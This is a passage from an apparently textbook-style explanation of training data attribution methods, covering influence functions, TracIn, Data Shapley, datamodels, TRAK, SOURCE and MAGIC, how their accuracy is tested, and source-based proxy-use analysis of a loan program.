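Koh and Liang made the formula practical for models with many parameters. One of their models, which classified handwritten digits, had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian would have had over 61 million entries. Their method finds H⁻¹∇L(q, θ̂) without writing out the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian. Multiplying a vector by one record's share of the Hessian takes about as long as computing that record's gradient. The method does this calculation once per query, and then requires only the gradient for each training record.

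"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compares influence estimates with the results of retraining on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The first test used logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, with 55,000 training records. For one misclassified image, the researchers took the 500 records with the largest estimated influence, deleted each in turn and retrained the model. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished converging, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86 over 100 records. This second result is limited evidence because the network had only 2,616 parameters and each retraining continued from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

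The formula was less accurate for a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. The second derivative of the loss gives no information about how close a record is to the corner, so the formula greatly overestimated the effects. Computing the influence with a smoothed version of the loss raised the correlation to 0.95.

Koh and Liang also showed that two models can classify an image correctly while relying on different training records. The training set had 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. One model was Inception v3, a large image network, with all but its last layer frozen. The other was a support vector machine that compares images by the distance between their pixels. Both correctly classified a test image of a fish. For the support vector machine, training images farther from the test image in pixel distance had less influence, and nearby fish mostly helped while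 nearby dogs mostly hurt. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance. The two most helpful images for Inception shared the distinctive look of a clownfish, while those for the support vector machine matched the test image only superficially. Some dog images were also among the most helpful for Inception. These influence results come from a single test image.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang planted the fault themselves, so they knew what the method should find. They used data on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten in the data had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the new model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the records of the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times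 as influential as the next record. The records of the three who had returned pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it. The model's weights were less revealing, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child.

Influence functions can also be used to attack a model. Differentiating the formula with respect to a record's features shows which small change to that record would most harm a given prediction. Koh and Liang tried this on 591 test images that the dog-and-fish network classified correctly, choosing the training images to alter separately for each test image. Altering one training image, too slightly for anyone to see, reversed the prediction for 57% of the test images. Altering two reversed 77%, and altering ten reversed all but one. Developers can therefore use influence functions to measure how vulnerable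 a model is to tampering with its training data.

### Representer points

Researchers developed later methods partly to improve speed or accuracy. *Concept Influence* (2026) places these methods on a spectrum between retraining on many subsets of the records and estimating the effect of retraining from gradients. Some measure something other than a leave-one-out effect, so two methods can rank records differently without either being wrong.

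Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split the model's output into one contribution per record. A neural network's last layer multiplies a list of internal features, f, by a matrix of weights. If training includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights and the slopes for these weights have reached zero, the weights are a sum over the training records. The raw output for query q, before its conversion to probabilities, is then

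output for q = the sum, over all records i, of αᵢ × (fᵢ · f_q), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × the slope of record i's loss with respect to its own output

The product fᵢ · f_q measures how similar the record and the query are in the last layer's input. The factor αᵢ is large for records that the model still fits badly. A record can support a class or count against it, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. They don't show how deleting a record would change the output, because the deletion would also change every other αᵢ.

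Yeh and colleagues used the method on a network that confused antelopes with deer. It misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that counted most against "antelope". Each showed an antelope alongside another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal. The researchers suggested allowing several labels per image or removing such images.

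Speed is the method's main advantage. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it took about 7 seconds to prepare the last layer and then 0.1 seconds per query, compared with 267 seconds per query for influence functions. But the preparation replaces the model's last layer with a retrained version. Garima and colleagues object that the scores may not be faithful to the original model, and that it is unclear how to study a record's effect through the lower layers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) similarly notes that influence functions draw on the entire model. However, researchers often restrict influence functions to the last layer too, to save time, as Yeh and colleagues did in their comparison on animal photographs.

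### TracIn

All the calculations so far start from the finished model. TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, follows the training run that produced it. Suppose that each training step uses a single record. The step changes the parameters, which changes the query's loss, and the method credits that change to the record:

ideal score of z = the sum, over every step t that used z, of L(q, θₜ) − L(q, θₜ₊₁)

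The scores of all the records add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training. Because of this completeness, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares TracIn to Integrated Gradients. (Sundararajan helped to write both papers.)

The ideal score would require choosing the query before training begins. Garima and colleagues therefore estimate each change from gradients, using copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, that developers often save during training:

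score of z ≈ the sum, over the saved checkpoints, of (step size) × ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(q, θ)

A record scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the query's, so that a training step that reduces the loss on one also reduces the loss on the other. The method doesn't use a Hessian, and the finished model need not be at a minimum. It computes one gradient per record at each checkpoint. In a small digit network, the estimated change in loss at each step correlated at 0.978 with the actual change. That figure doesn't include the error from using only a few checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies as a threat to accuracy. Garima and colleagues found that different checkpoints highlight different records, probably because the model learns some classes earlier than others.

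*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, says TracIn differs from earlier methods in perspective, since it keeps the training set fixed and measures change over time. The line y = θx shows how much this can matter. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.01 and uses the three records in order, and the query is again (4, 4). In the first pass, the three steps reduce the query's loss by 0.63, 2.36 and 8.00, so the third record looks by far the most helpful. Its steps push θ upwards, which helps until θ reaches 1 and hurts after that. By the twelfth pass, its ideal score has turned negative. The influence function uses only the final parameters, so it would always count the record as harmful to this query.

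### Data Shapley

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies the Shapley value to records. The formula is the same as for features, except that S is now a set of records and v(S) becomes V(S), the performance of a model trained only on those records.

Leave-one-out measures the effect of adding a record only to the set of all the other records. Data Shapley averages this effect over sets of every size, so a copy of another record still gets credit for the sets that lack the original. Ghorbani and Zou argue for it from three fairness conditions: a record that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable records get equal values, and a record's value under the sum of two performance scores is the sum of its values under each. Performance usually means accuracy on a whole test set, but it can also be the negative loss on one query.

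The same formula works for the five records in the loan leaf if V is the approval share, counting an empty leaf as 1/2. The approval gets a value of +0.357 and each refusal gets −0.164. The five values add up to −0.30, the difference between 0.20 and 1/2. The corresponding leave-one-out effects are +0.20 and −0.05, which add up to zero. By that measure, a refusal's effect is a quarter the size of the approval's, instead of nearly half.

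To avoid training a model on every subset, Ghorbani and Zou add the records in a random order, retrain after each addition, stop once performance is close to its final level, and average over many orders. This still takes a lot of training for a large model. They also valued whole sources of data, including 22 health centres whose UK medical records were used to predict colon cancer. One centre, Nottingham, had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but at Nottingham the patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age.

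These values depend on the other records in the set. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls this a fundamental limitation, because the values are specific to one fixed dataset and don't account for the randomness in how it was collected. This is a problem for pricing data, but it matters less for explaining a decision by a model whose training set will not change.

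### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts the result of training from the list of records included. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train many models on random subsets of the records and note each model's output for one query. They then fit a linear formula to the results:

predicted output after training on S = w₀ + the sum of the weights wᵢ of the records in S

with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The weight wᵢ estimates how much the presence of record i changes the output, on average over the random subsets. Because every output comes from a newly trained model, the weights describe what the training procedure tends to produce and not one particular model. A lender could use them to study its way of building models, but they might not fit the specific program that refused the applicant.

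This takes an enormous amount of computation. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images, and more on subsets of other sizes. They could train 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, so the 300,000 alone would take over a week. But the same networks can be reused for every query, so explaining 10,000 images takes little more training than explaining one.

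The weights also let one search for groups of records. Ilyas and colleagues picked 300 test images, used the weights to choose training images to remove, and retrained to check the effect. For about half the test images, removing about 200 to 250 training images, or 0.4 to 0.5% of the training set, was enough to make the model wrong on average. Changing labels required far fewer records, with 35 wrong labels enough for half the test set. Label changes are also more effective in the loan leaf. Reversing the refusal takes four deletions, but only two changes from refusal to approval, since the leaf would then hold three approvals and two refusals.

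### TRAK

TRAK tries to get close to the accuracy of datamodels without their cost. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, start from logistic regression, where a good formula for the leave-one-out effect already exists. For a record xᵢ with the positive label, the effect on the raw output for a query x is about

x ᵀ H⁻¹ xᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

H is the Hessian of the total loss, pᵢ is the probability the model gives the record's correct label, and hᵢ is a form of leverage. The effect has the opposite sign for a record with the negative label. The divisor is the same kind of correction that made the estimate exact for the line y = θx.

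To use this for a neural network, Park and colleagues approximate the network with a model that is linear in the parameters, using the gradient of the network's output in place of the features x. Each gradient has one entry per parameter, so they use random projection to compress it into a much shorter list. Their method, TRAK, needs only a handful of trained models, while datamodels need thousands. They report that TRAK can match datamodels on images and text while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. The approximation assumes that a network behaves roughly like its linear version when the training set changes, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

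| Method | What a record's score measures | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated change in the query's loss after deleting the record | One calculation with the Hessian per query, and one gradient per record |
| Representer points | The record's share of the model's raw output | One refit of the last layer, then a quick product per record |
| TracIn | The fall in the query's loss during steps that used the record | One gradient per record at each checkpoint |
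| Data Shapley | The average gain from adding the record to other sets of records | Retraining on growing sets in many random orders |
| Datamodels | The average effect of the record's presence on newly trained models | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs |
| TRAK | Estimated leave-one-out effect on the output | A few training runs and one compressed gradient per record for each |

### Why similar records are not enough

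Unlike a search for similar records, all of these methods use the labels and the training of the model. With the line y = θx, for example, a query at x = 1 has the same feature value as the first record, but deleting that record changes the prediction by only 0.05. Deleting the third record, the least similar one, changes it by 0.64.

For logistic regression, the influence formula combines the similarity between the record and the query with the record's loss and the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang tested what the last two terms contribute by leaving each one out. Without the loss, many records that the model already fitted well seemed to matter much more than they did. Without the Hessian, every digit image with the query's label seemed to help the prediction and every other image seemed to hurt it, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images count as similar to some degree.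 In fact, many images with the query's label hurt the prediction.

Influential records often look like the query. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the largest datamodel weights consistently resembled the image being explained, and they used the weights to find test images with near-copies in the training set. But Park and colleagues warn against judging a method by whether the images it picks look plausible.

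Software for finding similar records can still be useful. Garima and colleagues suggest storing every training record's gradients at each checkpoint and searching for those closest to the query's gradients. The search is fast, and it returns records with high TracIn scores because it compares gradients instead of features.

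## How accurate are record-based explanations?

A list of influential training records can look plausible and still be wrong. Researchers check a list by changing the training set, retraining the model and comparing the result with the prediction based on the list. They may remove a single record, many random groups of records, or the records at the top of the list. A method for producing these lists can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

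### Removing one record

The most direct test is to delete a record, retrain the model, and measure the change in the query's loss, repeating this for a sample of records. Researchers then correlate the measured changes with the estimated ones. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of numbers lie to a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

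In a large neural network, the effect of a single record is hard to measure. Deleting one record among tens of thousands usually changes the model very little, while a new random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the records, can change it much more. Suppose the query's loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting a record changes the average loss by 0.01. Even after 800 training runs with the record and 800 without it, the measured difference would have a standard error of 0.005, half the size of the effect.

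In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that every method they tested scored much lower when the test removed one record than when it removed many. They cite earlier work in which the noise from retraining was often larger than the effect of removing one record.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any prediction into two parts:

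average squared error = (prediction − average output over seeds)² + variance of the output over seeds

Studying the records cannot reduce the variance, because the records are the same in every run. Researchers can average over seeds to describe the training procedure, or fix the seed to measure how one specific model would have differed. The distinction doesn't matter in the loan example, where learning the decision tree involves no random choices.

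### Removing random groups

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, grew out of the work on datamodels and TRAK. It tests larger changes to the training set, which stand out better from the noise:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each with, for example, half the records.
2. Train the model on each subset, usually with several seeds, and average the outputs for the query.
3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the records in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
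4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the averaged outputs, then average it over many queries.

This requires many training runs. For CIFAR-10 photographs, Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets with 20 seeds for each, or 2,000 runs. For small regression tasks, they used 100 seeds per subset, or 10,000 runs.

Because the LDS compares rankings, a method can get a perfect score even if its estimates are the wrong size. For example, for the line y = θx fitted to the records (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), influence functions rank the three subsets of two records correctly and so have an LDS of 1, but their estimate of the effect of deleting the third record is only 36% of the true effect.

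Random subsets also rarely isolate a small group of influential records. In Koh and Liang's hospital experiment, the records of four children dominated one wrong prediction. A random 1% of the training set would contain all four about once in a hundred million draws. A high LDS is therefore only indirect evidence that a method would estimate such a group's effect correctly.

### Removing the top of the list

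A third test is closer to what a user of the explanation sees. Bae and colleagues took 100 test cases that a model classified correctly and, for each one, removed the records that a method ranked as most helpful. They then retrained the model with three seeds and counted how many cases it now got wrong. They tried six removal sizes, which takes up to 1,800 training runs per method. As a control, they removed random records with the same label as the test case.

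A correct list can fail this test if too few records are removed. In the applicant's leaf of the loan tree, with the tree's splits fixed, all four refusals count against her, but removing three of them leaves a tie, so a test that removed only those three would not produce an approval. The test also ignores records that hurt the prediction, and it doesn't check the order of the records it removes.

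Some researchers avoid retraining by checking whether a method can find mislabeled records, or documents that contain a given fact. Bae and colleagues warn that it is often unclear how these tasks relate to the effect of removing records. A method could find every mislabeled record because those records have unusually high loss, yet be unable to predict how deleting them would change the model's output for any particular query.

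### The evidence that influence functions are fragile

Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this result mostly did not hold for other networks.

The first experiment used a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on measurements of iris flowers. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects of deleting records was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.51. Increasing the width of a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with an approximation made only a small difference, which suggests that most of the error came from treating a deletion as a very small change in a record's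 weight.

With weight decay, the correlation on MNIST was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Without weight decay, it was only 0.35 even for the smallest network. But on CIFAR-10, three of the five networks had higher correlations without weight decay, so no simple rule ensures reliable estimates. Each of these figures comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence, so the comparison between networks is rough.

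For the smallest network, influence functions were fairly accurate for the records they ranked highest but much less accurate for lower-ranked ones. Even among the top records, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. An explanation for a particular person could therefore be poor even when the average accuracy is good.

The largest experiment used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and all correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining in this experiment was an unreliable check. Basu and colleagues left out one image and trained the finished model for two more passes through the data, rather than retraining from scratch. When they did the same without leaving anything out, the loss on one test image still fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of one training image.

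In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) likewise went back to the earlier experiments and examined both influence functions and the procedures used to validate them.

### What influence functions estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that influence functions predict retraining badly in neural networks. They argue that the functions give accurate answers to a different question. They split the difference between the influence estimate and the result of retraining into five parts:

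- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining from the original starting point can end at a different minimum from retraining that begins at the finished parameters. Influence functions only describe the area around the finished parameters.
- **Proximity gap.** Adding a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal, a step called damping, has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the finished parameters.
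- **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped before reaching a minimum, part of the change after retraining comes from the additional training.
- **Linearisation error.** The influence formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- **Solver error.** Software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

The line y = θx gives a simple example of the non-convergence gap. Suppose training stops early, at θ = 1.2. If we delete the record (1, 1) and train to the minimum, θ rises to 1.692, an increase of 0.492. But training to the minimum with all three records would also have raised θ, to 1.643, so only 0.049 of the increase comes from the deletion.

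Bae and colleagues removed this nuisance by defining a new target, the proximal Bregman response function or PBRF. For the deletion of record z, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) × the sum of D(new output, old output) over all records − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ is the finished parameters, and the Bregman divergence D measures how far an output has moved from its old value. For squared loss, D is the squared difference between the old and new outputs. The formula favours parameters that fit z worse, but penalises changes to the model's other predictions and to its parameters. At θ = 1.2, with no damping, the PBRF raises θ by 0.015 when we delete (1, 1), and the influence estimate is 0.014. These two values are close to each other, but neither matches the 0.049.

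In experiments on MNIST, the researchers deleted 20 random records, one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and each of three targets.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
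| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining are even lower than most of those Basu and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that they mostly tested the records with the highest estimated influence, while the random records here would have had smaller effects.

Across image, regression and language tasks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were larger than the linearisation and solver errors. For a small language model trained for only ten passes through the data, the non-convergence gap was the largest. Increasing the damping reduced the two errors but widened the proximity gap. The 2022 paper also found no strong relation between a network's depth and the size of the gaps, contrary to Basu and colleagues.

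Influence functions agree with the PBRF partly because Bae and colleagues defined it using the same local assumptions that influence functions make. The agreement is still informative, because the linearisation and solver errors could have been large and mostly were not. Whether the PBRF is worth knowing is harder to settle. The 2022 paper argues that it is adequate for finding influential or mislabelled records, which seems right for a developer who will inspect each record anyway. It would not justify telling a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if a certain record had been missing.

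### Following the training run

A different approach is to work out how deleting a record would have changed the training run itself. This is called unrolling. Suppose a training step uses record z alone. Leaving it out changes the parameters by the size of that step, and every later step then shrinks or stretches the change:

change in the final parameters ≈ (I − ηH) × … × (I − ηH) × η∇L(z, θ)

The gradient is from the step that used z. Each later step contributes one factor (I − ηH), where η is that step's size, H is its Hessian and I is the identity matrix.

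We can check this on the line y = θx, starting at θ = 0 and training on the three records once, in order, with a step size of 0.01. The first record raises θ by 0.02. The second record's step multiplies that contribution by 0.92 and the third's by 0.82, which leaves 0.015. This matches the result of training without the first record, which gives θ = 0.426 instead of 0.441. At the minimum of the loss, however, deleting the same record raises θ by 0.049. The first record raises θ early in training and lowers it later, so even the direction of its effect depends on when training stops.

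Exact unrolling needs the model's parameters from every training step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model anyone had used it on by 2024 had about 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE (an acronym unrelated to source code), approximates unrolling from six saved checkpoints. It divides the training run into a few segments, usually three, and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each.

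Within a segment of K steps, the method replaces the inverse Hessian of the influence formula with a gentler function. In a direction where the loss has curvature σ, the influence formula multiplies the gradient by 1/σ, and SOURCE multiplies it by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and K = 100 steps, the influence formula and SOURCE agree almost exactly for a curvature of 1. For a curvature of 0.01, the influence formula gives 100 and SOURCE gives 9.5. Training moves slowly along such a flat direction, so 100 steps are too few for deleting a record to have the full effect that the influence formula predicts. With only one segment, SOURCE approximates an influence function with damping, and its formula also gives the damping value, which researchers otherwise have to pick by hand.

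Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and a search for similar records, on models with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. With one training run per method, SOURCE had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) on the tasks they tested. When they averaged scores over ten runs, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10, where it was still better than the other methods at finding records whose removal reversed a prediction.

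SOURCE's advantage was clearest where influence functions are least justified. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted 30% of the labels or target values and stopped training after three passes. In another, they trained a model on one dataset and then on a second, and asked how records from the first stage affected the final model. Unlike influence functions, SOURCE can separate the two stages. However, it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximation of the Hessian, because it repeats the work at each checkpoint. A version that averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much computation as influence functions.

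### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom computed the effect of each record's weight exactly, for one specific model. Their method, MAGIC, gives every training record a weight of 1 and differentiates the model's loss on the query through the whole training run with respect to those weights. The result is a metagradient, a gradient with respect to a choice made before training.

The calculation starts with the slope of the query's loss at the final parameters and moves back through training one step at a time. At each step, it computes how much the weight of each record in that step affected the loss, then carries the slope back to the step before. A record's influence is the sum of its contributions over all steps. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group of records by adding up their influences and reversing the sign. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm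 saves some and recomputes the rest.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training records, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects about right, while the other methods got even the order of magnitude wrong.

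Part of this gap comes from the choice of test. Methods such as TRAK are designed to predict the average over seeds, while Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the seed and tested predictions for one model. Even a perfect prediction of the average would miss whatever was peculiar to that model. But a method that works for single models can also predict the average if its results are averaged over several seeds, whereas the result for a single model can't be recovered from the average.

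MAGIC is still a straight-line approximation, so its accuracy fell as the researchers removed more records, up to 20% of the training set. It also requires smooth training, in which a small change in a record's weight causes only a small change in the metagradient. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes how to modify them and reports applying metagradients to models with up to two billion parameters. A simple alternative is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then ignores the effect of records during those steps. Either way, a lender would need to plan for MAGIC before training its model.

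The main obstacle to using MAGIC for many queries is that each one takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, this takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and influence functions take 20 to 100 times as long. But those methods need little extra computation for additional queries. MAGIC repeats the full computation for each one, so explaining 10,000 images would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs.

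In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by measuring weighted sums of queries, since one backward pass can measure a sum as easily as a single query. If many queries depend on similar records, a few well-chosen sums can reveal most of the pattern of influence. Each sum needs one backward pass and one additional forward pass, and the method then estimates every query's influences from the results.

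The choice of sums depends on the purpose. One version, MAGE, is designed to recover the actual influence values, so it concentrates on queries with large influences. The other, SPELL, weights all queries equally, which suits the LDS. Chen and colleagues report that each version beat the available alternatives at its own task, on a CIFAR-10 network and a language model with 92 million parameters.

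### Optimisers and learning rates

Methods that follow the training run can only be as accurate as their description of it. Most of them assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mismatch affects accuracy. They removed a record from a single training step, completed the rest of the run, and compared the actual change in loss with the estimated change.

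For GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text, the correlation was 0.37 when the formula assumed plain gradient descent and 0.73 when it followed AdamW. The biggest relative improvement, for a small image network, was from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still close to no relation at all. (MAGIC avoids the mismatch because it differentiates through the optimiser's own running averages.)

With the right optimiser, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and with the number of steps after the deletion. For Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.67 when Deng and colleagues cut the learning rate to a twelfth of its original value. So a developer can't assume that a method checked on one training run will work on another with larger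 steps.

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each record without retraining. Its estimates had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors. An explanation could use such a formula to mark the records whose scores are probably less accurate.

### Language models

Attribution is harder for language models because they learn from enormous collections of text, often in several stages, and most researchers cannot retrain a large one to check an explanation. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to apply influence functions to language models. They aimed to estimate the PBRF and made the calculation feasible with EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the Hessian that SOURCE also uses.

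EK-FAC influence functions were among the methods that did no better than random guessing in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B. The test measured the effects of retraining, while Grosse and colleagues were estimating the PBRF, so the result doesn't show that they calculated the wrong thing. But a high score in their kind of study shows only that the finished model's answer is sensitive to a document in the PBRF's sense, not that the model would have answered differently if it had never seen the document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a reformulation with more realistic assumptions.

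The more accurate methods have so far been tested only on tracing outputs to fine-tuning data, in experiments on Gemma-2B and Llama 3.2-1B. If one of these models outputs a fact it learnt in pretraining, the method can show how fine-tuning affected the answer but can't identify the document the fact came from. The LDS of 0.97 for Gemma-2B is therefore no evidence of how accurately the method would trace outputs to the far larger pretraining collection.

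*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by how much it improves decisions about pretraining data. It adds that the documents that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Developers could apply this standard to large models, where leave-one-out tests are impractical. But attribution scores could be useful for choosing data and still explain individual answers badly.

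### Causes and lookalikes

One can also search the training text for passages that resemble the model's answer, without estimating influence. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Another approach compares the internal features that the model computes for each text. Both are fast and require no gradients. Bae and colleagues point out that these methods don't estimate what would happen if a document were missing from the training data, and can't identify documents that made the answer less likely.

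A language model might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia after training on a thousand documents that say so. A word search would return those documents. Deleting any one of them would probably not change the answer, although together they may well have been decisive. A quiz about European capitals could also have taught the model to answer such questions with just the name of a city. That quiz might affect the answer more than any single page about Canberra, but a search for "Australia" would not find it. An article that calls Sydney the capital shares many words with the question, even though it would have pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

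A text match shows that the training set contained the statement, which helps when checking whether the model could have copied a passage or where a false claim might have come from. A long word-for-word match is stronger evidence of copying than a shared fact, since two writers rarely produce the same long passage independently. But if the passage appears in many documents, the match can't show which copy influenced the output.

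To find out whether a matching document also caused the answer, researchers have to measure or estimate the effect of removing it and its near-copies from the training data. They can measure this for a small model by retraining it, but for a large model they have to rely on an estimate that nobody has checked at that scale.

### When the training data is closed

All of this requires access to the training records. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) calls attribution for these models largely unsolved and notes that commercial services do not disclose what data they train on. An outsider can't delete a record, draw random subsets or search the training text if the company keeps that text secret.

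Access to a model's parameters isn't enough to explain an answer by its training records. With the parameters alone, a researcher can compute the gradients for a query and for any document, and check whether the two point the same way. But she doesn't know whether the document was in the training set, and a document the model never saw can have a gradient very similar to the query's. She also can't compute the Hessian of the original training loss, because it is an average over all the training records. Searching the public web has the same weakness, since a page that matches the answer may not have been in the training data.

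Some methods need more than the training records. SOURCE requires checkpoints from the training run, and MAGIC requires the starting parameters, the order of the records and the optimiser's settings, so that the run can be repeated exactly. If the developer didn't keep these, an auditor with full access to the data could only train a new model and study that.

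## How can a program's source explain its decisions?

A source-based explanation doesn't need the training records, so an auditor can produce one even if the lender has deleted its past cases. The main method, by Datta and colleagues, searches a program for proxy use, in which an intermediate result both tracks the protected trait and affects the output.

Datta and colleagues start from the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for using shopping histories to work out which customers were pregnant and marketing baby items to them. They then invent two retailers to show that decisions alone may not reveal whether a program infers pregnancy. The first identifies pregnant customers by purchases such as prenatal vitamins, and hides the pattern by also advertising baby products to people who aren't pregnant and rarely look at adverts. The second chooses customers by two products,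 one that suggests pregnancy and one that suggests its absence. Neither retailer's adverts are associated with pregnancy, but only the first retailer's program contains a step that predicts it.

### Splitting a program in two

Datta and colleagues write a model as a program made of arithmetic, comparisons, logical operations and if-then-else choices. Decision trees, random forests, linear models and rule lists all fit this form. The lender's tree becomes

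if I then (if A then B else not B) else refuse

where "B" means "approve if B is 1" and "not B" means "approve if B is 0".

To split the program, the method cuts out one expression and puts a variable, U, in its place. Cutting out the part in brackets gives:

- the inner computation, p₁: if A then B else not B
- the rest of the program, p₂: if I then U else refuse

Replacing U with p₁ restores the original program. Since p₁ returns "yes" exactly when A equals B, its result is always the opposite of Z.

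Every expression in the program, from a single feature up to the whole program, gives a split like this. If an expression appears in several places, the method replaces it in each combination of those places in turn.

### Two measurements and two thresholds

Under the strict definition, an intermediate result P is a proxy for Z if you can always work out each from the other. The names of the values don't matter, so "A equals B" is as good a proxy as "A differs from B".

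Real proxies are rarely perfect, so Datta and colleagues also define a graded version. It uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

association = 1 − [H(P | Z) + H(Z | P)] / H(P, Z)

H(P | Z) is the uncertainty about P that remains once Z is known, and H(P, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result equals the information that P and Z share, divided by H(P, Z), so it is 0 if P and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

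Influence measures whether the result matters to the decision. The method draws two people at random, x and x′, runs the program on x, and replaces the result of p₁ with the one for x′:

influence = the probability that p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))

This is Quantitative Input Influence applied to an intermediate result instead of a feature.

In the loan program, the check on A and B shares one bit with Z, which is all the uncertainty there is, so its association is 1. Replacing its result can only affect applicants with high income, who are half the population, and the replacement differs from the original half the time. Its influence is therefore 1/4. The same calculations for other expressions give:

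| Expression | Association with Z | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 1/4 |
| A | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, in both places | 0 | 1/4 |
| if A then B else not B | 1 | 1/4 |
| The whole program | 0.21 | 3/8 |

The final decision shares about 0.31 bits with Z. Dividing by their joint entropy of 1.5 bits gives 0.21.

A program has proxy use if at least one expression has an association with Z of at least ε and an influence on the decision of at least δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, only the check on A and B qualifies, and income fails the association test. An expression that predicts Z but doesn't affect the decision would fail the influence test.

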